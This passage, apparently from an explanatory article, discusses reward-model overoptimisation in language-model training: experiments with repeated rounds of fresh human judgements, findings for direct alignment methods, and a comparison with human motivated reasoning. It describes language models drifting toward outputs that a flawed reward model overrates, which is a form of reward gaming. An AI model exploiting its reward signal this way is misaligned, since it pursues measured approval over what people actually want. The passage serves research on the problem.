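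The method worked best when the researchers pooled the judgements from all rounds and restarted the language model from its original state each time. When they instead started each round from the previous round's model, as the 2022 calculation assumes, the model failed to recover from earlier overoptimisation, and its average true reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Fresh judgements evidently improved the reward model more easily than they repaired a language model that had already adapted to the reward model's errors. The language model in this experiment was tiny by current standards, so larger models may need a different number of rounds.

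Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem, because *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on people's preferences. It is also hard to predict how many judgements would be enough. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect.

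The comparison with people is loose. A reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains against it, but the brain's predictor can change with every outcome. People can also avoid learning about outcomes, whereas a language model can't avoid new judgements because engineers decide when to collect them. Byrnes thinks an AI that could choose what to learn from would also be susceptible to motivated reasoning.

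The largest difference between overoptimisation and motivated belief is that overoptimisation doesn't depend on comfort. The language model's answers drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, whereas a patient waiting for a biopsy result can get relief from a hopeful thought. That relief is itself a real outcome, and in Byrnes's model it would strengthen the thought days before the result could correct it.
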